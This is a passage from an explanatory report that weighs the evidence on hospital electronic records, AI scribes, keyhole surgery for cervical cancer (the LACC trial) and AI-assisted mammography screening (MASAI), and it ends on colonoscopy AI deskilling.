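Each of the four studies compared a hospital with itself at an earlier date, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. Longhurst acknowledged this about Stanford, which had also changed its intensive care staffing, set up rapid response teams for patients who suddenly got worse and started a training programme for new nurses. The comparison with 42 other hospitals accounts for national trends, but it cannot separate the effect of the computers from the effects of those other changes.

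In Pittsburgh, the five months after the installation ran from autumn to early spring, when children may be sicker, but a comparison of matching five-month periods still showed a rise in deaths. A bigger limitation is that the study ended after five months. According to Longhurst, the increase came entirely from the first three months, and the hospital later reversed it. If so, the increase was a temporary setback during the transition, and a longer study would have found a smaller average increase.

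Hospitals also choose which results to publish. Longhurst's team decided to write up its figures after seeing that deaths had stayed low for more than a year. A hospital that saw little change has less reason to write a paper, so the published cases probably exaggerate both the dangers and the benefits of a typical installation.

Lyons, Sward and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of computerized provider order entry (CPOE) on length of stay*, found lower mortality after computerised ordering across 104,153 admissions. But the study again covered a single medical centre with no comparison group, so even this large sample cannot show whether computerised ordering caused the decline.

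### Results from 3,249 hospitals

Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, followed thousands of American hospitals from 2008 to 2013. They counted how many basic electronic functions, such as medication lists and computerised prescribing, each hospital had in 2008 and how many it added each year. They compared these counts with the 30-day death rate among patients aged 65 or over admitted with any of 15 common conditions.

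| Electronic function | Difference in death rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each function in place in 2008 | 0.11 higher at the start |
| Each of those functions, per further year | 0.09 lower |
| Each function added after 2008, per year | 0.21 lower |

The average hospital had 5.7 functions in 2008 and a death rate of 13.46%. Its estimated penalty at the start was 5.7 × 0.11 = 0.63 points compared with a hospital that had none. It then gained 5.7 × 0.09 = 0.51 points a year. For any number of functions, the time needed to make up the initial penalty is

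0.11 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 1.2 years.

The paper's abstract gives the initial penalty as 0.11 points, as does the detailed account in Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2018). Dworetzky (2018), in *Switch to electronic health records tied to fewer hospital deaths*, quotes Reuters as reporting 0.11 additional deaths per 100 admissions. *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018), a press release from Adler-Milstein's university, UCSF, gives 0.011 points, which would shorten the break-even time to about six weeks, but this is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point.

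Even with the right figure, 1.2 years is only a rough guide. The 0.11 comes from comparing hospitals that had different numbers of functions in 2008, and those hospitals may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Many had installed their functions some time earlier, so the calculation counts time from 2008 rather than from installation. It also assumes that the improvement was equally fast every year.

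Mortality showed no initial rise when hospitals added functions after 2008. If installation itself caused deaths, they should have risen most clearly then. Yearly averages may have hidden a rise that lasted only a few months. Hospitals may also have learned from their first attempts. *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates* (Meszaros, 2018) quotes the researchers' suggestion that small hospitals lacked the money and experience to install their first functions well, and did better with later ones.

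The later gains look too large to have come from electronic records alone. A fall of 0.51 points a year would add up to about 2.6 points over five years, nearly a fifth of the deaths in the sample. Most of the improvement came from small and non-teaching hospitals, while large and teaching hospitals that adopted the technology did not do significantly better than those that did not. Lin and colleagues think that small hospitals may have adopted the records as part of a wider effort to improve care, which would account for some of the gains.

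The evidence makes a lasting rise in deaths unlikely, but outcomes probably worsened for a time at some hospitals. It is unclear how long this lasted or how many patients died during it. Longhurst warned in 2010 that the HITECH payments rewarded hospitals for installing systems quickly instead of properly. He said that if only one hospital in ten already had computerised ordering, there were not enough experienced people to install it in the other nine at the same time.

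Electronic records may also make hospitals more fragile. Losing a paper chart affects one patient, but when the computers go down, staff can lose access to everyone's records and orders at once. Mortality averaged over five years is a poor measure of that risk.

### Doctors at the screen

The burden on doctors has lasted much longer than the dip. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* cites research suggesting that clinicians spend two hours on documentation for every hour with patients. It also cites a national survey in which 77% of respondents said that excessive documentation made them stay late at the clinic or work from home. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency doctors, in which 31% reported more than six hours a week of after-hours charting.

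Many doctors connect documentation with burnout. In a 2018 survey described by Healthcare Dive, nearly two-thirds of doctors said they were burned out, depressed or both. Documentation was the most common explanation, cited by 56%, while 24% cited the extra time at the computer.

These surveys do not show how much of the problem electronic records caused. Doctors also wrote notes when records were on paper, and billing rules and regulations would have required paperwork in any case. Doctors who were very satisfied with their record system were less likely to be burned out, which might mean that better software reduces burnout, or that burned-out doctors like their software less.

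### AI tools that write the notes

Since about 2023, many clinics have bought AI tools to reduce this work. An AI scribe transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor checks and corrects.

Early results without a comparison group were very encouraging. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. But clinicians who are keen to try a new tool may feel better for a month whether or not it helps, and some would have recovered anyway.

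Randomised trials give a better test. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies of AI scribes that measured workload or burnout, and considered two randomised trials the best of them. In one, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Mental workload scores, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. Doctors also reported less exhaustion from work.

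The tools saved doctors much less time than those scores might suggest. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing each note than doctors who carried on as usual. Those using DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends five minutes on each note, a 9.5% saving would be just under ten minutes a day.

The product that saved less time therefore produced the larger drop in workload scores. Doctors may find it a relief to listen without typing, even when the work takes as long. But they knew whether they had an AI scribe, and people who expect a tool to help them tend to report that it did.

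*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that, in a simulated clinic, the tools cut note-taking from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, a reduction of 69%, though visits were not significantly shorter. This was a much larger saving than in Lukac's trial, partly because doctors there used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. Even so, a 69% saving in a third of visits would be about 23% overall, more than twice what the better product achieved.

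The review's pooled estimate from studies that measured documentation time was an average saving of 0.24 standard deviations. The 95% range ran from a saving of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61, so the true average could be anything from a large saving to a substantial increase in time. The review also includes a warning that two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot, dominate the research.

The effects on patients are even less clear. Clinicians in the six health systems felt they gave patients more attention and found it easier to fit in urgent appointments. None of these studies measured whether patients became healthier. In Lukac's trial, doctors occasionally noticed errors in the drafts that could have mattered medically. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the main dangers as leaving out something the patient said, adding something nobody said, and misunderstanding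 people with different accents. A mistake the doctor misses goes into the permanent record, where the next doctor may rely on it.

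## Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

The studies of electronic health records compared hospitals with themselves or with one another, so it remained uncertain whether the computers had changed death rates. Surgeons did run a randomised trial of keyhole surgery for cervical cancer. Women who had the keyhole operation died at nearly three times the rate of women who had the older one. When the first results came out in 2018, more than half of American women having the operation were already getting the keyhole version.

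### The open and keyhole operations

Early-stage cervical cancer usually means a tumour under 4 cm across that has not spread beyond the cervix. The standard treatment is a radical hysterectomy. As *Current Updates on Surgical Management of Patients with Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* explains, the surgeon removes the uterus, the cervix, the upper part of the vagina and the tissue beside the cervix, and checks the pelvic lymph nodes for cancer. The operation cures more than 80% of patients.

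In the open version, the surgeon makes a long cut in the abdomen. In the keyhole version, which doctors call minimally invasive, the surgeon makes a few small cuts, inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room, and works with a camera and long instruments. Some surgeons control the instruments from a console, using robotic arms.

A surgeon first reported a keyhole radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer in 1992, but the technique was hard to learn. It spread quickly only after American regulators approved robots for gynaecological surgery in 2005. *Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* (Melamed, Margul and colleagues, 2018) reports that keyhole surgery's share of these operations in the United States rose from 1.8% in 2006 to 31.1% in 2010. Estimates for the years just before 2018 range from 56% to nearly 75%.

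### Why surgeons switched

Many studies without random assignment found that women lost less blood, had fewer complications and went home sooner after keyhole surgery. Randomised trials had also found it safe for cancer of the uterus. Pedro Ramirez, a surgeon at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, told The Cancer Letter (*Ramirez*) that most papers on cervical cancer had concentrated on the days around the operation and few had examined whether the cancer came back.

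The studies that did examine this found no difference. But hospitals that took up keyhole surgery largely stopped doing open surgery, so most of these studies compared recent keyhole patients with earlier open-surgery patients. The earlier patients often had bigger tumours, and their doctors had poorer scans for choosing who should have surgery and less effective follow-up treatment.

In one such study, the cancer returned in 10.1% of women after robot-assisted surgery and in 10.4% after open surgery. However, 11% of the open group had large tumours, compared with 4% of the robot group, so the robot group should have done better. The similar recurrence rates were therefore a warning, but the researchers found them reassuring.

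Guidelines in the United States and Europe accepted both operations. Ramirez said some women refused to join MD Anderson's trial because the doctors who referred them there had already told them that keyhole surgery was better. Early software for reading breast scans also spread before anyone had shown that it helped patients.

### The LACC trial

Ramirez led the Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial, which enrolled women at 33 centres worldwide from June 2008 to June 2017. To take part, a centre had to submit results from at least ten keyhole radical hysterectomies and two unedited videos. The trial randomly assigned 319 women to keyhole surgery and 312 to open surgery (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018, *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer*). Surgeons decided whether to use a robot, and did so in about 16% of the keyhole operations.

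The researchers wanted to show that keyhole surgery treated the cancer no worse than open surgery, so that patients could have the easier recovery without extra risk. Because a trial can never show that two treatments are exactly equal, they set a limit on the loss they would accept, a design called a non-inferiority trial. They expected 90% of the open group to be free of cancer after 4.5 years, and they would accept keyhole surgery only if they could rule out a rate more than 7.2 percentage points lower than the open group's.

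In June 2017 the independent safety committee noticed more deaths in one group and asked the researchers to pause. Further follow-up confirmed the imbalance, and the trial stopped recruiting at 631 of the planned 740 women. The table combines the first report with the final results, which *LACC Trial* (Ramirez and Coleman, 2024) presented after the full 4.5 years of follow-up.

| | Keyhole | Open |
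|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 319 | 312 |
| Cancer returned, 2018 report | 27 | 7 |
| Deaths, 2018 report | 19 | 3 |
| Cancer returned, final report | 37 | 11 |
| Deaths, final report | 28 | 10 |
| Disease-free at 4.5 years, final report | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Alive at 4.5 years, final report | 90.6% | 96.2% |

The final gap in disease-free survival was 11.1 points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 15.8). The whole interval is well above zero, so the trial showed that keyhole surgery was worse, rather than just failing to prove it safe. The gap in overall survival was 96.2 − 90.6 = 5.6 points, or about 56 more deaths per 1,000 women after keyhole surgery.

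The first report overestimated the relative risk. It put the death rate in the keyhole group at 6.0 times that in the open group, based on only 22 deaths, but the final estimate was 2.71 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.59). When a trial stops because of a striking difference between groups, chance has often made that difference look larger than it is. Between the two reports, nine more women died in the keyhole group and seven more in the open group.

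The trial also found little of the expected benefit from keyhole surgery. Women typically spent three days in hospital after keyhole surgery and five after open surgery, but complications in the first six weeks were about equally common, at 25.3% and 25.7%, and quality of life was similar. Ramirez said that with newer recovery programmes, women generally went home one day after open surgery.

Surgeons could see the shorter hospital stays, but they had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. At the trial's rates, a surgeon who did ten keyhole operations a year would lose about 10 × 0.056 = 0.56 extra patients from each year's group, or roughly one every two years. Those deaths would often come long after the operation, and most of the surgeon's patients would do well.

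### Evidence from American cancer records

Melamed and colleagues' study, published alongside the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used records of 2,461 American women who had the operation between 2010 and 2013, about half of them by keyhole surgery. The keyhole patients tended to live in richer areas, have private insurance and have smaller tumours, all of which should have helped them.

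To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated each woman's chance of having keyhole surgery from her age, tumour size, income, hospital and other details. They gave more weight to women who had the less likely operation. For example, a woman with an 80% chance of keyhole surgery who had open surgery would count as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 women, because only about one in five similar women had open surgery. After this weighting, 9.1% of the keyhole group had died within four years, against 5.3% of the open group. The method cannot adjust for anything the records leave out, but the trial does not have that weakness and also found more deaths after keyhole surgery.

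Melamed and colleagues also found that national survival after radical hysterectomy was steady from 2000 to 2006, then fell by about 0.8% a year until 2010 as keyhole surgery spread. That is probably too steep a fall for keyhole surgery to explain alone. If 31.1% of women had keyhole surgery in 2010 and it raised their risk of death by 3.8 points, national survival should have dropped by about 0.311 × 3.8 = 1.2 points, but four years at 0.8% comes to about 3%. The lower end of the researchers' range, 0.3% a year, would match that estimate.

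Roni Nitecki and colleagues later pooled 15 studies without random assignment and found more recurrences and deaths after keyhole surgery than after open surgery, according to The ASCO Post's *Meta-analysis of Survival After Minimally Invasive vs Open Radical Hysterectomy*. Unlike many earlier reviews, theirs included only studies that had tried to adjust for differences between patients, as Columbia University's *New Study Confirms Superiority of Open Surgery for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* notes. Some European specialists in keyhole and robotic surgery were unconvinced, and their 2020 position paper, *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, cites other studies of similar size that found no difference in recurrence.

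### Why the cancer may have come back

The two groups in the LACC trial had similar tumours and similar treatment after surgery, so the operation itself probably caused the worse outcomes after keyhole surgery. The trial could not show which part of the operation was responsible.

Ramirez suspects that keyhole surgery spreads cancer cells. The tumour sits on the surface of the cervix and can lie exposed to the inside of the abdomen for some time during the operation. Surgeons also usually push an instrument through the cervix to move the uterus, which may dislodge tumour cells. Animal studies suggest that the carbon dioxide used to inflate the abdomen helps such cells settle on its lining.

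A Korean study of 128 keyhole patients supports the idea that exposure matters. The cancer returned in about eight of 49 women (16%) when surgeons cut the cervix free inside the abdomen, and in about four of 79 (5%) when they made that cut through the vagina. These numbers are small, and the methods were not assigned at random. In the LACC trial, 23% of recurrences in the keyhole group had spread through the abdomen, compared with 9% in the open group, according to Houston Methodist's *Laparotomy Superior to Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomies*. However, the open group had only 11 recurrences, so its 9% represents one woman.

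The idea would also explain why keyhole surgery works well for other cancers. Cancer of the endometrium, the lining of the uterus, is usually small and enclosed, so surgeons can remove the uterus without exposing the tumour. Randomised trials found similar survival after keyhole and open surgery for endometrial cancer and for some cancers of the bowel, bladder and stomach. Surgeons had reason to hope that these results would carry over to the cervix, which is part of the uterus, but the results did not. Ramirez stressed that his trial should not make women with endometrial cancer fear keyhole surgery.

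### Objections to the trial

Sahar Salehi and Henrik Falconer, surgeons in Stockholm who run a newer trial, accept that LACC sets the current standard of care but do not consider the question settled. In *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard* (2025), they criticise how LACC checked surgeons' skill. Keyhole surgery takes a long time to learn, and ten operations may be too few. If so, part of the harm was a transition dip that practice would have removed. The trial did not check skill in open surgery.

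They also note that all the recurrences in the first report came from 14 of the 33 centres, which might point to a few weak surgical teams. Chance could explain much of this. If every centre had treated the same number of women at the same risk, about 12 centres would still have had none of the 34 recurrences, compared with the 19 that actually had none. The expected number would be higher if some centres had recruited only a few women. Ramirez and colleagues found no clear pattern across centres.

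Another complaint is that surgeons in the trial mostly operated without robots, which later became the usual tool. Among the 45 women who had robot-assisted surgery, disease-free survival was 10.4 percentage points lower than in the open group. The gap was almost the same for keyhole patients operated on without robots, but 45 women are too few to settle the question. Melamed and colleagues had far more robot patients, about 80% of their keyhole group. Those robot patients died at 1.61 times the rate of open patients, so the robot alone is unlikely to remove the danger.

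The open group also did better than the researchers had expected, with 96% free of disease instead of 90%. Ramirez and colleagues reply that other studies of open surgery had found rates of 93–94%. The trial also assigned women to the two operations at random, so if they had unusually good prospects, both groups would have benefited.

Salehi and Falconer also think 48 recurrences are too few to justify discarding an established technique. The small number makes the size of the harm uncertain, but there is little doubt that there was harm, because the confidence interval for the risk of recurrence or death from the cancer runs from 2.0 to 7.6 times the open group's. Falconer is on the board of Surgical Science, which makes simulators for training surgeons. Medtronic, which sells instruments for keyhole surgery, helped pay for LACC, so any bias from its money would probably have favoured the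 keyhole operation.

The best-supported objection concerns very small tumours. *Minimally invasive versus open surgery for women* examined 6,230 American women whose cancer was visible only under a microscope and found no significant difference in survival. Keyhole patients went home after 1.4 days on average, compared with 3.1 after open surgery. But many of these women had a simpler hysterectomy, which removes less tissue. For tumours under 2 cm, Melamed and colleagues estimated that the death rate was 1.46 times as high after keyhole surgery, but the range of 0.70 to 3.02 includes both a lower death rate and one three times as high.

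### Surgery since 2018

MD Anderson stopped offering the keyhole operation as soon as it learned the results, and American guidelines changed before the full paper appeared. American and European guidelines still favoured open surgery in January 2026. But in Houston Methodist's *Pivotal Cervical Cancer Study Finds Open Surgery Superior to Minimally Invasive Techniques*, Ramirez, who had by then moved to that hospital, said he was still seeing women whose curable cancer had spread after a doctor recommended keyhole surgery.

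More women probably died because good evidence came late. In 2018 Ramirez estimated that surgeons in the United States performed 1,500 to 1,700 radical hysterectomies a year, 56–60% of them keyhole, or about 900. If keyhole surgery raises the risk of death by 3.8 percentage points (the American records) to 5.6 (the trial), each year's operations led to roughly 35 to 50 extra deaths. There may have been as many again in other countries, where cervical cancer is more common.

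Three newer trials are testing whether surgeons can make the keyhole operation safe. One is in China. The other two, RACC in Europe and ROCC in North America, compare robot-assisted with open surgery and do not allow the manipulator. If all three go as planned, together they will record 552 recurrences or deaths, more than ten times as many as LACC did.

RACC's first results, from 900 women, came out in October 2026. Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026) reports complications during surgery, mostly minor, in 5.7% of the robot group and 10.0% of the open group. Within 30 days, 33.4% of the robot group and 34.8% of the open group had had a complication, and overall recovery was similar. Salehi, who led this part of the study, called the expected benefits of the robot "limited". The researchers are still tracking recurrences,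 and they warn against using these early results to judge whether the robot-assisted operation is safe for treating cancer.

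## Software that reads breast scans

Radiologists have used two generations of software to help find breast cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays). The first spread through American clinics after 1998. Like keyhole surgery for cervical cancer, it was widely adopted before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. It cost more than $400 million a year, and large studies found no benefit. A randomised trial in Sweden tested the second, and radiologists using it found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading than those working without it.

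### Measuring a screening programme

Screening programmes X-ray healthy women every year or two to find cancers while they are small. A radiologist who sees something suspicious calls the woman back for more tests. In many programmes two radiologists read every scan separately and settle disagreements at a meeting. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that this requires radiologists to read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, while programmes are short of radiologists.

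Suppose 1,000 women attend a screening, and seven of them have a breast cancer that is found either then or before the next screening. The numbers below are invented but close to those of a Swedish programme.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Told all is well | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 7 | 993 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, here 5 ÷ 7 = 71%. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom radiologists do not call back, here 978 ÷ 993 = 98.5%. The 15 healthy women who were called back had false alarms. False alarms cause anxiety and sometimes lead to an unnecessary biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing.

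Because nearly everyone screened is healthy, a small drop in specificity affects many women. Among 1,000 women screened, a drop from 98.5% to 95% would raise the number of false alarms from about 15 to about 50. A radiologist can also raise sensitivity by calling back more women, so sensitivity and specificity are hard to interpret separately.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between one screening and the next, after a woman has been told that her scan was clear. Some grew quickly after the scan, and others were visible on it but overlooked. They tend to be more aggressive and are more often fatal than cancers found by screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Counting them takes a year or two of follow-up, but their number is a better guide to whether screening protects women than the number of cancers it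 finds.

### Computer-aided detection

The first generation, computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. American regulators approved it in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare increased what it paid for the software. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

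The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries, published a study of the software in 2007 that covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities installed the software during those years, so the researchers could compare their results after installation with their earlier results and with those of the 36 facilities that never installed it.

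| Per 1,000 mammograms at the seven facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With the software, radiologists called back 31 more women per 1,000 and found almost no extra cancers. The researchers estimated that radiologists could tell a scan with cancer from a cancer-free one 92% of the time without the software and 87% of the time with it. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had scans after the installation, so that rise could easily be due to chance.

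Lehman and colleagues tested whether the 2007 study's results could be explained by radiologists still learning to use the software, or by software that had since improved. They used 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so a temporary drop in performance while radiologists learned to use it does not explain them.

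Among 107 radiologists who read some scans with the software and some without it, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup. Scans were not randomly assigned to the software, and radiologists may have used it more on difficult ones. The researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity, time since the last mammogram and other factors, but could not rule out that possibility.

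Medicare paid about $7 a scan for the software, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues used these figures to calculate their total of over $400 million a year. Diana Buist, one of the researchers, said the technology had "taken off without adequate analysis of the harms and benefits", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-tech mammogram tool doesn’t boost cancer detection, study shows* (2015).

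### Good results in the laboratory

The evidence behind the approval came mainly from tests on selected sets of mammograms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a typical experiment. Nineteen radiologists read 120 sets of scans, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With the software, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without it, but they also called back more of the healthy women, 23.9% instead of 16.9%.

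In that set, about one woman in four had cancer, compared with well under one in 100 in a screening clinic. If the same changes carried over to 1,000 women, five of whom had cancer, the software would help find about 0.5 more cancers (5 × 0.099) and cause about 70 more false alarms (995 × 0.07). A clinic would easily notice the extra callbacks but would struggle to notice the gain that looked impressive in the laboratory.

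Radiologists in clinics also had to deal with many false marks. In the experiment, the software marked an average of 2.8 places per case, and marked something in 82% of the healthy women. Lehman and colleagues work through the most optimistic estimate, a 20% increase in sensitivity. A radiologist would then find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, but would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. People who dismiss thousands of false marks are likely to dismiss some true ones too, just as doctors with electronic health records start to ignore warnings when there are too many.

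The software could also mislead radiologists by leaving a cancer unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible cancer abnormal if the software had not marked it. The radiologists apparently took the missing mark as evidence that the spot was harmless, but the software was never accurate enough to justify that.

Computer-aided detection did better in a European randomised trial that compared one radiologist using the software with two radiologists working without it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that the software could be an alternative to the second reader. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so the software was added to the usual work instead of replacing a second reader.

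### The MASAI trial

The second generation uses neural networks, programs trained on large numbers of past scans to recognize cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which tested one of these products, Transpara, at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support.

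The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer, with 10 the highest, and pointed out suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports the results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The table gives the later results. The number of cancers found comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the rest comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity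 comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. When two readers each read every scan, 100 scans take 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves about 112, which is one reading per scan plus a second for roughly one scan in eight.

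The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase when most women's scans had only one reader. Like the keyhole surgery trial, it was a non-inferiority trial, and the researchers would accept AI-supported reading only if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly met this standard.

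News reports overstated the trial's evidence for the 12% reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) both reported that AI reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 41% of the time even if AI made no difference.

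The interval cancers in the AI group also seemed less dangerous. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of types more aggressive than the slowest-growing one, and the other group had 59. This difference of 16 has a standard error of about √(43 + 59) ≈ 10, so it is suggestive but could be luck. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptions. The trial gives strong evidence that AI-supported reading found more cancers and saved work, and reasonable evidence that it did not miss more, but it did not show that fewer women went on to have serious cancer.

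### Routine screening in Germany

Volunteer sites in a trial may not represent ordinary clinics, but Germany has since provided evidence from everyday screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered more than 460,000 women at 12 sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use the software. The expert panel's position paper reports that 18% more cancers were found and that the share of called-back women who had cancer rose by 20%, which would be a rise from 15 in 100 to 18 in 100, for example. The extra cancers therefore did not come from calling back more women.

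The German radiologists' freedom to choose when to use AI is also the study's main weakness, because the scans they read with it may have differed from the rest. But the gain was similar to that in the randomised trial, which used different software. The panel also cites another non-randomised study, in which the number of cancers found rose by 17%, while false alarms fell by 32% and the amount of reading fell by 34%.

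### What changed between the two generations

The software became more accurate. The first generation marked something on the scans of most healthy women. A Norwegian study compared two versions of the product used in MASAI. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers. MASAI used the older version, so clinics that buy the product now are getting a version the trial did not test, though it is probably at least as good.

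Clinics also changed how they divided the work. Computer-aided detection gave a radiologist more to look at on every scan, whereas in MASAI the software selected which scans a second radiologist would read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's score. If that score was high enough, the scan was discussed at a meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This found more cancers than two radiologists alone, but it did not reduce the number of readings.

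MASAI introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. In the European trial of the older software, the software also replaced the second reader, and the result was roughly as good as with two radiologists. The result in MASAI was better, which suggests that the more accurate software accounts for at least some of the extra cancers found.

The two generations of software also faced different tests before they spread widely. Regulators approved computer-aided detection on evidence from selected scans, and payments for its use then made it routine. The Swedish researchers tested the newer software in a randomized trial, following women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. If American clinics had run such a trial before Medicare raised its payments, they might have avoided more than a decade of spending on the older software.

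American clinics cannot apply MASAI's result directly. The trial showed that one radiologist with AI, plus a second for the riskiest scans, does better than two radiologists. It did not test whether adding AI would help a clinic that has always used one radiologist find more cancers. American clinics also call back about 9% of women, compared with 2% in Sweden, so their radiologists might respond differently to the software's scores.

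### Whether the extra cancers matter

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have caused harm. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, so she has surgery or other treatment she didn't need. The worry is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still inside the milk ducts and may never spread.

Results from computer-aided detection supported this worry. Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists detected 1.2 of these early growths per 1,000 women with the software and 0.9 without it, but did not detect a higher rate of invasive cancer, which has begun to spread into surrounding tissue. Software of that generation was good at spotting specks of calcium, which often accompany growths inside the ducts.

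Most of the extra cancers found in MASAI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The expert panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The evidence is better than it was for the older software, but some invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm, particularly in older women.

In the trial, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those working without it (6.4 versus 5.0), but the rate of interval cancers was only 0.21 per 1,000 lower (1.55 versus 1.76). This suggests that only about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years. The trial's figures do not show whether the rest would have been found at the next screening, when they would have been larger, or would never have caused symptoms.

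The rise in sensitivity does not settle the matter either, because overdiagnosed cancers count as successes. Suppose every extra cancer had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had not fallen at all. Sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78%,

which is most of the way to the 80.5% that the trial recorded.

The next round of screening would give a clearer answer. If AI found cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at that round than women in the other group. If the extra cancers were mostly harmless growths that would not otherwise have been found, the numbers should be about the same. Deaths from breast cancer would be the best measure, but MASAI was not designed to compare them, and doing so would require many more women and years of follow-up.

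### Doctors who get used to AI

Software could improve results when it is switched on but make doctors worse at working without it. The first evidence of this from real patients came from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen raised this share by about 8 percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

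*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
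|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

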